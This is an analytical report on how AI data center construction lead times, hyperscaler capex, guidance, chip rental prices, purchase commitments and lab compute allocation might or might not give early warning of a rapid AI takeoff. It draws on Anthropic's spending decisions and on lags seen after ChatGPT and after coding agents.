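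Even projects under construction are often late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a Financial Times analysis of SynMax data, which found that some of the affected sites looked likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. One was a ten-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, workers had cleared six plots, but only one showed signs of building. OpenAI and Oracle both said their projects were on schedule. The images seem more convincing than these statements, and Epoch AI's June data also put the first capacity at Shackelford in January 2027.

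### Waiting for power

A hyperscale data center takes 18 to 36 months to complete, but the power equipment it needs can take longer. Quartz (2026) reports average lead times of 128 weeks (about 29 months) for large power transformers and 144 weeks (about 33 months) for the transformers that connect generators to the grid. Waits for gas turbines have reached seven years. New transmission lines take five to ten years to plan, permit and switch on.

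Some data centers open in 8 or 16 months, even though a transformer takes 29, partly because their builders start where power is already available or bring their own. The first buildings at Abilene could draw on a 200 MW substation that dates from 2022, two years before the land was cleared. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from May 2026. Civil rights and environmental groups had sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

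Sites with spare power are limited, and portable generators are also running short. Tom's Hardware reports that jet engines ordered in 2025 for use as generators will arrive between 2028 and 2030. A company that decided to expand on the first day of a takeoff could copy xAI only if it already had the equipment or could outbid someone who did. Otherwise, it would have to wait longer for equipment than many forecast takeoffs would last.

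### Ordering chips

Estimates of how far ahead companies buy their chips differ widely. Nvidia gives its most advanced chips to customers who commit 12 to 18 months in advance, according to an investment newsletter (ambitioncapital, *The Race for the Warm Shell*). But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, usually needs to buy servers and network equipment only a few months ahead (叶, *远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空，连2028年的算力都快没了*).

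Both may be right, because a buyer can reserve a share of production a year or more ahead and place the firm order later, and Amazon also designs some of its own chips. But the newsletter gives little support for its figure, and Jassy was responding to concerns about overbuilding, so he had a reason to stress how quickly Amazon could stop buying.

If Jassy is right, Amazon can cut its capital spending faster than it can raise it. When demand weakens, it can leave part of a finished building empty and not buy the servers and network equipment for that space, which make up two thirds of the cost. It can also fill its existing buildings within months if demand jumps, but any further expansion has to wait for new ones.

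Once chips arrive, installing them takes about three months. Epoch AI assumes a quarter between a chip's sale and its first use, which fits the three months at Abilene between the first racks and a full building of about 50,000 processors. Delays elsewhere can lengthen this. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips for Google, OpenAI and others, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could "ship significantly more". *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that he kept the forecast lower partly because late building shells and a shortage of memory chips, which Broadcom doesn't sell, might prevent customers from using its chips on time.

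Tan was confident of shipping $350 billion of AI chips over two years, but he warned that the 30 gigawatts of capacity they are meant for might not all be running by then. A chip maker's revenue can therefore rise well before laboratories have more computing power, and a reader who used revenue to measure that power would date the increase too early.

Chip makers also need time to expand. Broadcom is short of substrates, the small boards on which finished chips sit, and expects a facility in Singapore to ease the shortage somewhat in its 2027 financial year. It has already enlarged its factories for the lasers that link AI servers, and expects to add much more capacity over the next two years. If it takes one or two years to expand the supply of these fairly minor components, the supply of whole AI servers is unlikely to rise quickly when demand jumps.

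Shortages can raise capex without adding any computing power. In July 2026 Amazon raised its spending forecast for the year to about $220 billion. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) attributes $20 billion of that to higher prices for memory and other components. An analyst who saw only the new total might have concluded that Amazon was building 10% more.

### When the capacity is already sold

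On October 23, 2026, Jassy said on a podcast that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026 and nearly all of it for 2027. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* quotes him as saying that "a good chunk" of 2028 was sold too. He was talking about large blocks of capacity, since AWS always keeps some for customers who rent by the hour and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

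Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, has an incentive to describe demand as overwhelming, but some evidence supports him. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that software engineers had trouble renting even ordinary AWS servers on demand and described similar shortages at other providers. In Collins (2026), *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, Jassy also says that Amazon "could invest a lot more" and that doing so would not be a bad use of capital. This suggests that something other than demand, probably construction, power or chip supply, was limiting its spending.

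To see how slow expansion affects a warning from spending data, suppose a cloud company will have 100 units of computing power in 2027. It has sold 90 of them under long contracts and keeps 10 to rent by the hour. In January a laboratory automates its research and wants 20 more units immediately. It can get at most 10, and only by outbidding every other customer who wanted them. The hourly price rises, and smaller customers can't rent any. The laboratory signs a contract for 20 units for delivery in 2029, the earliest the company can supply that many together.

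The cloud company still has 100 units in 2027. Its capex for the year, the figure that investors watch most closely, may barely change, because it had already planned to spend as much as it could get buildings and equipment for. The laboratory's demand has added a large contract to the backlog and perhaps doubled or tripled the hourly price. If the factories had spare capacity, the same demand would have raised orders and then capex within a few months. Capex is therefore a weaker signal of a sudden change in demand when supply is tighter.

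### Rental prices

The hourly price of renting a chip is the fastest of these signals. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* is one of a group of daily indexes that also cover rents for six kinds of AI chip. A rental price can therefore be a day old, while the average dollar in a hyperscaler's newly published capex is more than two months old.

Prices are also noisy. In the last week of November 2026, the implied rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the rent for the newer, similar B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A general surge in demand should raise both rents. Unless something about the two chips' supply explains the difference, weekly changes of around 5% are probably too small to interpret.

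Different measures of the same chip's rental price also disagree. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions at specialist AI cloud companies put the older H100 at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher, in a sample of 36 listings reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An analyst who unknowingly switched from transaction prices to advertised prices would mistake this gap for a sharp rise in prices.

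The large blocks that Jassy described matter more than either series, and their prices are mostly private. A laboratory with a three-year contract can switch its chips to a new use without paying more. The switch would affect hourly prices only when the laboratory or other customers ran out of chips and sought more. Prices also rise when supply falls, for instance because memory is scarce. A sustained rise of perhaps 30% or more across several kinds of chip, with no news of a supply problem, would be worth investigating, but it would not show whether the new demand came from automated research or from a popular product.

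### Commitments for later years

Buyers who can't get more capacity now can still reserve it for later. According to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026), the large technology companies' commitments totaled close to $2 trillion in August 2026, including $811 billion from Google and $57 billion from Apple. The total is more than twice what the four biggest buyers expect to spend on capital in 2026.

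Companies can sign contracts for more chips and data center capacity within weeks, and nothing physical limits the size of those contracts. Commitments can therefore reflect a change of plans that current deliveries can't. Companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts within a few months, perhaps a year or two before the servers appear in capex.

The total is so large, though, that even a big order would be hard to see in it. An extra $50 billion, enough for more than a gigawatt of computing equipment and its buildings, would add only 2.5% to $2 trillion. It would be easier to see in one company's accounts, but even at Google it would add only about 6%. Higher memory prices would also raise the total. In a shortage, buyers may reserve more than they need because they expect to receive less than they ask for, so commitments could overstate demand.

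### What can change in weeks, and what takes years

These lead times put a rough floor under the spending delay, depending on the figure.

| Time needed | What a company could change |
|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Orders, leases, hourly rents, and who uses existing chips |
| 3 to 6 months | Servers in a finished building with power, if chips are available |
| 8 to 16 months | The first buildings on a new site, at the pace of xAI, Amazon or Oracle |
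| 15 to 33 months | A gigawatt campus, or a large transformer ordered today |
| 5 years or more | New transmission lines, and gas turbines at the longest waits |

Suppose a laboratory's owners decide on the first day of a takeoff to spend as much as they can. For about the first three months, their capex can rise mainly through higher prices and faster payment. After that, they can fill finished buildings sooner than planned, if they have any. Capex figures take about two months to publish, so a real increase in hardware would appear in them around month five at the earliest. New campuses would begin to add to capex later, and satellite images would show the cleared land well before the figures showed most of the spending.

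A laboratory can grow fastest by taking over chips that someone else is already running, and this may not show up in any of these figures. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would get access within the month to all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips and over 300 MW. The deal required no construction, and the chips' owner had already paid for them. Epoch AI checked a satellite image from June 15 and found no major changes at the site since February, apart from some solar panels.

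## How Anthropic plans its computing purchases one to two years ahead

Anthropic took over Colossus 1 at short notice, when its revenue was surging and it hadn't reserved enough computing capacity. Three months earlier, in the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a couple of years doesn't buy all the computing power he can get. Amodei explained why he would rather risk running short than order too much.

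### The $1 trillion order

Amodei had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years, meaning AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work a person can. He was much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions in revenue, which he thought might take another one or two years, or possibly five.

Data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, so in early 2026 Amodei had to decide how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Two more years at that rate would take annualized revenue (the current pace extended over a full year) from $10 billion to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare for that growth, Anthropic would have to order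 $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over the five-year contract Amodei assumed.

The table applies his alternatives to that order.

| Revenue growth from January 2026 | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | $1 trillion | None |
| 8.9 times a year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| 5 times a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
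| 10 times a year, starting a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. That is probably an exaggeration. If revenue were still growing ninefold a year, it would reach $1 trillion within two months, and lenders might well cover the gap. But the outcomes in the last two rows would ruin almost any company, and a forecaster could easily be wrong by that much. Even in the top row, all revenue goes to compute, leaving nothing for salaries.

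So Amodei bought enough for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for the full tenfold growth.

### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution made sense only for someone who expected slower progress. He would pay $5 trillion for a real country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the lab could put them to work on AI research.

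Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. He added that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute by 2027. He roughly estimated that the industry was adding 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that each year, which gives about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. On this view, the industry as a whole is building roughly as much as Patel expected, but no single laboratory can safely order that much.

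Patel's point about research seems the most relevant to a takeoff, since AI researchers inside a laboratory don't need customers. But they don't bring in money to pay for the data center, so revenue still limits how much computing a company can order unless investors will lend against inventions that don't exist yet. In early 2026, investors seemed to prefer restraint. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had proved its discipline.

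### What a modest order tells an outsider

A laboratory whose leaders expect a takeoff soon may therefore spend several times less than that belief seems to imply, so modest spending is weak evidence against a takeoff.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory's leaders expect a takeoff within two years. Leaders who don't expect one place a modest order 90% of the time. If leaders who do expect one placed a modest order only 10% of the time, then seeing a modest order should lower the outsider's estimate from 50% to 10%. If they reason like Amodei and order modestly 60% of the time, the same observation lowers it only to 40%. (All these percentages are invented.)

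Large orders are hard to interpret too. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasted Anthropic's approach with that of Amazon, which then planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet, which planned up to $185 billion. Those companies have large established businesses that can cover the losses from a mistake. The size of an order may depend more on how much the buyer can afford to lose than on when it expects a takeoff.

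In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI. A company can apparently plan for something close to a takeoff and still budget for ordinary growth in sales.

### Compute first, customers second

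Amodei's account of profit matters at least as much for a warning system. A laboratory fixes its total compute a year or more ahead. It sets a target for research's share, but the actual split depends on customer demand. In his simplified example, the laboratory pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other rows in the table below extend his example at the same $3 of revenue per dollar of customer compute.

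| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion loss |
| As forecast | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion profit |
| Strong | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion profit |

The compute bill is $100 billion in every row, so the difference doesn't appear in the laboratory's spending or its suppliers' capex. A laboratory can also choose to be in the top row. If it automated its research and wanted more compute for that work, it could turn customers away and move $20 billion of compute to the automated researchers within days. Its revenue would fall, which would look the same in its accounts as weak demand.

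Amodei gave two reasons why laboratories don't devote a much larger share of their compute to research. Research compute has diminishing returns, so raising its share from 50% to 70% allows a model only 1.4 times larger. And a laboratory without revenue couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year. The second reason would hardly matter in a takeoff of a few months. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, so it could have covered them at that rate for about two years without any revenue.

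The first reason may also weaken once AI does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples research labor and compute stays fixed, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, compared with four times as fast if research compute quadruples too. Automation therefore gives a laboratory a strong incentive to find more research compute. But if research already uses 60% of the laboratory's compute, diverting all the compute that serves customers would increase research compute by only two thirds and raise the speedup from 2.1 to 2.7. To go faster, the laboratory has to rent or build more compute, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

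### How much compute goes to research

Research already appears to use more than half of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, about 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI based these estimates on press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. The prospectuses of two Chinese developers with far less revenue show higher research shares, about 79% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in the first half of that year.

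*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research accounted for most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and customer use for less than a third. The research share therefore probably rose even as revenue grew rapidly, although the definitions may differ between the two years. The public learned this on October 26, almost four months after the half-year ended.

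Less is known about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but the split can't be worked out from that total. Even the total is unclear for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

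A laboratory can also reallocate compute within its research share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) puts AI-driven research at about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of July 13–20. Anthropic could have increased that about eightfold by moving all its other research compute to AI-driven research. Customers would not have noticed, and revenue, the compute bill and capex would not have changed.

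The 12% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. The figure came out 59 days after the week it describes, about the same delay as for a typical capex figure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a report every two weeks, checked by an independent auditor. They designed it to verify that laboratories had slowed down, but it could equally reveal a sudden move into research. They warn that a laboratory could mislabel its research or run it on someone else's computers, and they think tougher audits could keep the error to about 6%. For a fast takeoff, such a report would probably be more useful than anything in the financial accounts.

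### What happened in 2026

Amodei's trend was already a little out of date in February. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since it first reached an annualized $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025. Growth sped up at first in 2026, though Amodei had guessed it would slow somewhat. By May he was talking of 80-fold growth for the year, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes in *AI*.

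The first two rows below combine Nolan's figures with the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The ratios for the last two quarters come from Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute expense | Compute as share of revenue |
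|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Not given | About $3.4 billion | About 72% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | About $9.8 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's revenue jumped in the spring, growing faster than its compute spending, which rose by about 65%. Compute spending then rose by about 77% in the summer, faster than revenue. Anthropic met part of the demand with about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, roughly half of its compute bill for the quarter. The company says short-term compute currently costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals, and that this difference was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

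This was a downside of the caution that Amodei had described. Anthropic found a lot of extra compute within months by paying more, so his premise that a laboratory has to buy a year or two ahead doesn't always hold. Under the Colossus 1 contract, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026).

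Even so, the trillion-dollar order would have been a disaster. Anthropic's summer revenue comes to $68 billion a year, well above the roughly $42 billion it would have reached by mid-August had it grown at a tenfold annual rate since January. But growth of 47% a quarter is less than fivefold a year. At that pace, annualized revenue would be about $560 billion at the end of 2027, and the company would owe $1 trillion a year for the order.

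### The $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic has nevertheless made $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to its filing of November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) places about $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The amount due by the end of 2030 averages some $105 billion a year, about a tenth of the yearly bill that Amodei refused to risk. Contracts that Anthropic can cancel, or that depend on conditions not yet met, account for $213.8 billion, almost a quarter of the total. The company expects to pay another $150–175 billion, not included in the total, under deals without fixed amounts.

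A week earlier, readers of the prospectus had reached quite different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542–567 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion for deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for dedicated data centers. Adding these to Forlini's total gives about $790–810 billion, which probably explains the gap. An analyst who compared Forlini's total with the November figure would have seen a jump of over $300 billion in a week, most of it because the two counts included different items.

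As with Meta's Hyperion, outside financing vehicles pay for much of the construction. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of data centers and equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for it to such vehicles. One of them is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement. Broadcom and Google have agreed to cover some of the losses if the lease payments stop. This arrangement makes it easier for a laboratory to place orders far larger than its current revenue, though Anthropic is still responsible for the lease payments.

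The most useful number in the filing for early warning of a takeoff may be the $69.8 billion that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. It is about 1.8 times the summer's annualized compute bill. But Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has been quadrupling annually since 2023. If that continued, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion over the same 12 months. It would have to buy another $30 billion of compute just to stay on that trend, so even a large new order might not be a sign of a takeoff.

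## How long earlier surges in AI demand took to reach spending figures

No takeoff has happened yet, so any estimate of the spending delay must be based on similar events. Demand for AI has surged twice in recent years, first after OpenAI released ChatGPT and again when coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, spread from late 2025. In both cases, buyers' spending guidance turned upward within about five months, while reported capex took at least eight months to do so.

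### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the table counts months from that day.

| Date | Months | What investors learned |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2023 | 2 | Meta cuts its 2023 capex guidance from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion |
| April 25, 2023 | 5 | Microsoft expects a large increase in capex next quarter |
| May 24, 2023 | 6 | Nvidia forecasts revenue of $11.0 billion, after $7.2 billion the quarter before |
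| July 25, 2023 | 8 | Microsoft's capex is up 37% on the previous quarter; Alphabet's is lower than analysts expected |
| Early February 2024 | 14 | The big four's total for 2023 is about the same as for 2022 |
| Late April 2024 | 17 | First accounts for 2024, a year in which the total grew 62% |

The earliest change was a spending cut by Meta, which canceled several data center projects and said it was moving to a cheaper design that could support both AI and other work (Meta 2023). Meta spent $28.1 billion in 2023, about a fifth less than the middle of the range it originally forecast.

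Microsoft changed course first, probably because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could see the demand directly. More than 2,500 customers were using its OpenAI service, ten times as many as a quarter earlier. On the April earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood predicted a "material sequential increase" in capex for AI infrastructure (Microsoft, 2023). But an analyst could easily have missed the signal. Hood gave no figure, reminded analysts that this spending normally varies from quarter to quarter, and expected AI to add only about one percentage point to the growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. One question on the call was about why customers had recently cut back their use of Azure.

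The confirmation delay for the next jump was close to zero because the jump was far larger than the forecast's margin of error. Nvidia (2023) reported quarterly revenue 13% lower than a year earlier, but forecast a rise of 53%, or $3.8 billion, for the following quarter. The margin of error was 2%, or about $0.2 billion.

Alphabet's July results were harder to interpret because its AI spending was growing while its total capex was below forecasts. It spent $6.9 billion on capex in the quarter, against analysts' forecasts of around $7.9 billion, according to DCD, a data center news site. Finance chief Ruth Porat said Alphabet was buying many more AI servers, but it was also spending less on offices, and some data center construction was late. MBI Deep Dives' *Alphabet 2Q'23 Earnings Update* quotes her as expecting investment to rise through the rest of 2023 and again in 2024.

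Total capital spending by the big technology companies hardly moved in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $155 billion that year. Voronoi puts the 2022 figure at $162 billion for those four plus Oracle. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Microsoft's capex rose 45% in 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud business both cut theirs. Google took more than a year to speed up its spending noticeably, even though its managers had declared an internal "Code Red".

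Nvidia's biggest customers could buy AI servers in place of ordinary servers, offices and warehouses, which is partly why Nvidia's sales could rise sharply while those customers' total spending stayed flat. A takeoff could begin the same way, with the mix of purchases changing well before the total.

### Coding agents

The second surge has no release date, so the months below are counted from the end of November 2025. That date is a rough choice, and a start two months later would shorten every delay by two months. The table gives each company's guidance for 2026 in billions of dollars, mostly from Fitzgerald's quarterly tallies.

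| Published | Months | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | −1 | Higher than 2025 | Much higher than 2025 | Bigger rise than in 2025 | No calendar-year figure | None |
| By early February 2026 | 2 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140+ (estimate) | 640+ |
| Late April 2026 | 5 | 200 | 180–190 | 125–145 | 190 | 695–725 |
| Late July 2026 | 8 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
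| Late October 2026 | 11 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent $416 billion in 2025, so their first guidance for 2026 implied growth of about 55%. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's figure of $200 billion was well above Wall Street estimates. But all four had signaled higher spending in October, before the agents spread, and companies usually settle a year's budget in the autumn, so agents probably had little effect on the February figures.

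The April guidance is a better candidate. The middle of the range rose by about $65 billion, but $50 billion of that came from replacing Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft with the company's first published calendar-year figure. Fitzgerald also quotes Microsoft as saying that higher component prices accounted for roughly $25 billion of its $190 billion figure.

In July, an accounting change made Microsoft appear to cut its capital spending plans by $15 billion. The company now assumes its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which are excluded from capital spending. It said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

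If we add that $15 billion back, guidance rose by about $100 billion between February and October. Higher component prices account for up to $45 billion of this, made up of Microsoft's $25 billion and the $20 billion that Amazon added in July because of memory prices. That leaves about $55 billion for extra hardware, or 9% of the February total. That figure may be too high, because Alphabet and Meta didn't say how much of their increases came from prices. Alphabet attributed its July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity.

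Reported spending rose later.

| Quarter | Capex of the four | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Months at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $114 billion | 18% | 76% | −1 |
| October–December 2025 | $128 billion | 12% | 65% | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | $133 billion | 4% | 72% | 5 |
| April–June 2026 | $172 billion | 29% | 77% | 8 |
| July–September 2026 | $210 billion | 22% | 84% | 11 |

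The figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Fitzgerald's newsletter, Platformonomics (2026). Anyone looking for the effect of AI agents in the accounts would have seen capex growth of only 4% in April and no jump until late July.

Nvidia's forecast gave no dramatic warning this time. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, the company reported revenue of $81.6 billion and forecast $91.0 billion for the next quarter, a rise of 12%. The clearest signal from suppliers came from the memory market. On May 29, six months after the start date, *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), by the chip market research firm TrendForce, raised the firm's forecast for the 2026 memory market by 61%, from $552 billion to $889 billion. TrendForce attributed the increase to AI agents, but much of the extra revenue came from higher prices, which had begun climbing in the second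 half of 2025.

### Which figure moved first

| Figure | After ChatGPT | After coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' guidance | 5 months (Microsoft, in words only) | 2 to 5 months |
| Suppliers' revenue forecasts | 6 months (Nvidia, up 53%) | 6 months (TrendForce on memory, up 61%) |
| Reported capex, first company | 8 months (Microsoft) | 8 months or less |
| Reported capex, all four | 14 to 17 months | 8 months |

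In both cases, buyers' guidance changed first and reported capex changed last. In 2023, the guidance came only a month before Nvidia's forecast and was much vaguer and far less convincing.

The group's capex responded faster the second time, probably because the companies were already building. In early 2023 they were still cutting back after the pandemic, and new projects take time to start. In 2026 they had sites under construction and equipment on order, which they could try to speed up. A takeoff that began now would also start with projects under way, so eight months seems the better guide.

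Those eight months combine the spending delay and the reporting lag. Microsoft's increase in 2023 and the group's in 2026 both came in an April-to-June quarter, four to seven months after each surge began, and the companies published their results about a month after the quarter ended. This report's opening illustration allowed three months for the spending delay and two for the reporting lag. Replacing those five months with eight raises its total from 11 months to 14, which is too slow for a one-year takeoff.

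Orders may give slightly earlier notice. Dell, which builds servers, took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers in the quarter to July 2026 and recognized only $16.4 billion of revenue from them. Purchase commitments were less helpful. Alphabet's rose 14%, from $811 billion in Shilov's August count to the $924 billion Fitzgerald reports for the end of September. Its capex grew by about the same percentage over the quarter.

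### TrendForce's forecast for 2027

Forecasters also lagged behind. TrendForce forecasts combined capital spending by the big four, Oracle and the largest Chinese cloud companies. In October 2025, its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied growth of about 24% for 2026. *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised this to 79% by May 2026, and by October 2026 the firm expected growth of 106%, to $957 billion. TrendForce added ByteDance to the group between these forecasts, but that explains little of the increase.

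TrendForce now expects cloud providers' capital spending to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%, citing more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments that some suppliers demand.

TrendForce doesn't put a dollar figure on dearer components, but its server forecasts allow a rough estimate. It expects revenue from AI servers to grow from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, or about 92%, while shipments grow 36%. Revenue per server would therefore rise by

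1.92 / 1.36 − 1 ≈ 41%

which accounts for slightly more than half of the growth. Some of that 41% pays for more powerful machines, so it overstates pure inflation. Dell's experience also points the other way: its AI server revenue doubled in a year mainly because it sold more units.

TrendForce's figures for memory are harder to believe. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory at 47% of these companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Suppose they spend $100 in 2026, with $47 going to memory and $53 to everything else. With the 50% growth that TrendForce expected at the time, they would spend $150 in 2027, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Spending on buildings, processors and power equipment would fall by 9% in a year when AI server shipments grow by a third. The 68% therefore looks too high. The 47% may be too high as well, since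 the research firm SemiAnalysis puts memory at about 30% of hyperscalers' capex in 2026, according to Digital Today.

### How many reports it takes to be sure

The agent surge shows that a jump in demand can be hard to confirm from capex data. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the capex of the big four and Oracle from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. The October guidance implies that the four will grow by 73–78% in 2026. The surge more than doubled Anthropic's revenue in one quarter and helped sell out cloud capacity, but annual capex growth stayed within the range of the existing trend, probably in part because supply was tight. In another piece, *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, Epoch AI had calculated that the five would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Company statements and analysts' projections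 at the time pointed to slower growth, so the year's increases surprised people who trusted guidance more than people who trusted the trend.

A takeoff might cause a bigger change. Suppose capital spending is growing at 80% a year, which is about 16% a quarter, and the quarterly rate suddenly doubles to 32%. Spending would then triple every year.

The number of reports needed depends on the noise. The quarterly totals and annual comparisons that Fitzgerald gives allow us to work out growth for the last eight quarters. It ranged from about zero to 29%, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. Assume that this noise is independent from quarter to quarter, and that an analyst declares a change once average growth over *n* reports exceeds

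16 + 2 × 10 / √n

percent. Random noise alone would pass this test about 2% of the time at each report.

| Reports at the new rate | Average growth needed | Chance of passing if growth has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 34% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 28% | 78% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% |

An analyst who wants a roughly 80% chance needs three reports. The third comes out six months after the first, and this confirmation delay is twice the one in the opening illustration.

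An analyst could do better by adjusting for seasonal patterns, which cause some of the noise. Growth was close to zero in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the first quarter of 2026, but 26% and 29% in the second quarters of those years. Fitzgerald noticed that Meta's spending also tends to dip at the start of the year. After this adjustment, the remaining noise is only about 4 points, and a doubling would stand out in a single report. But two years is a short record for estimating a seasonal pattern. If the true noise is 8 points, two reports would give about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a confirmation delay of three months.

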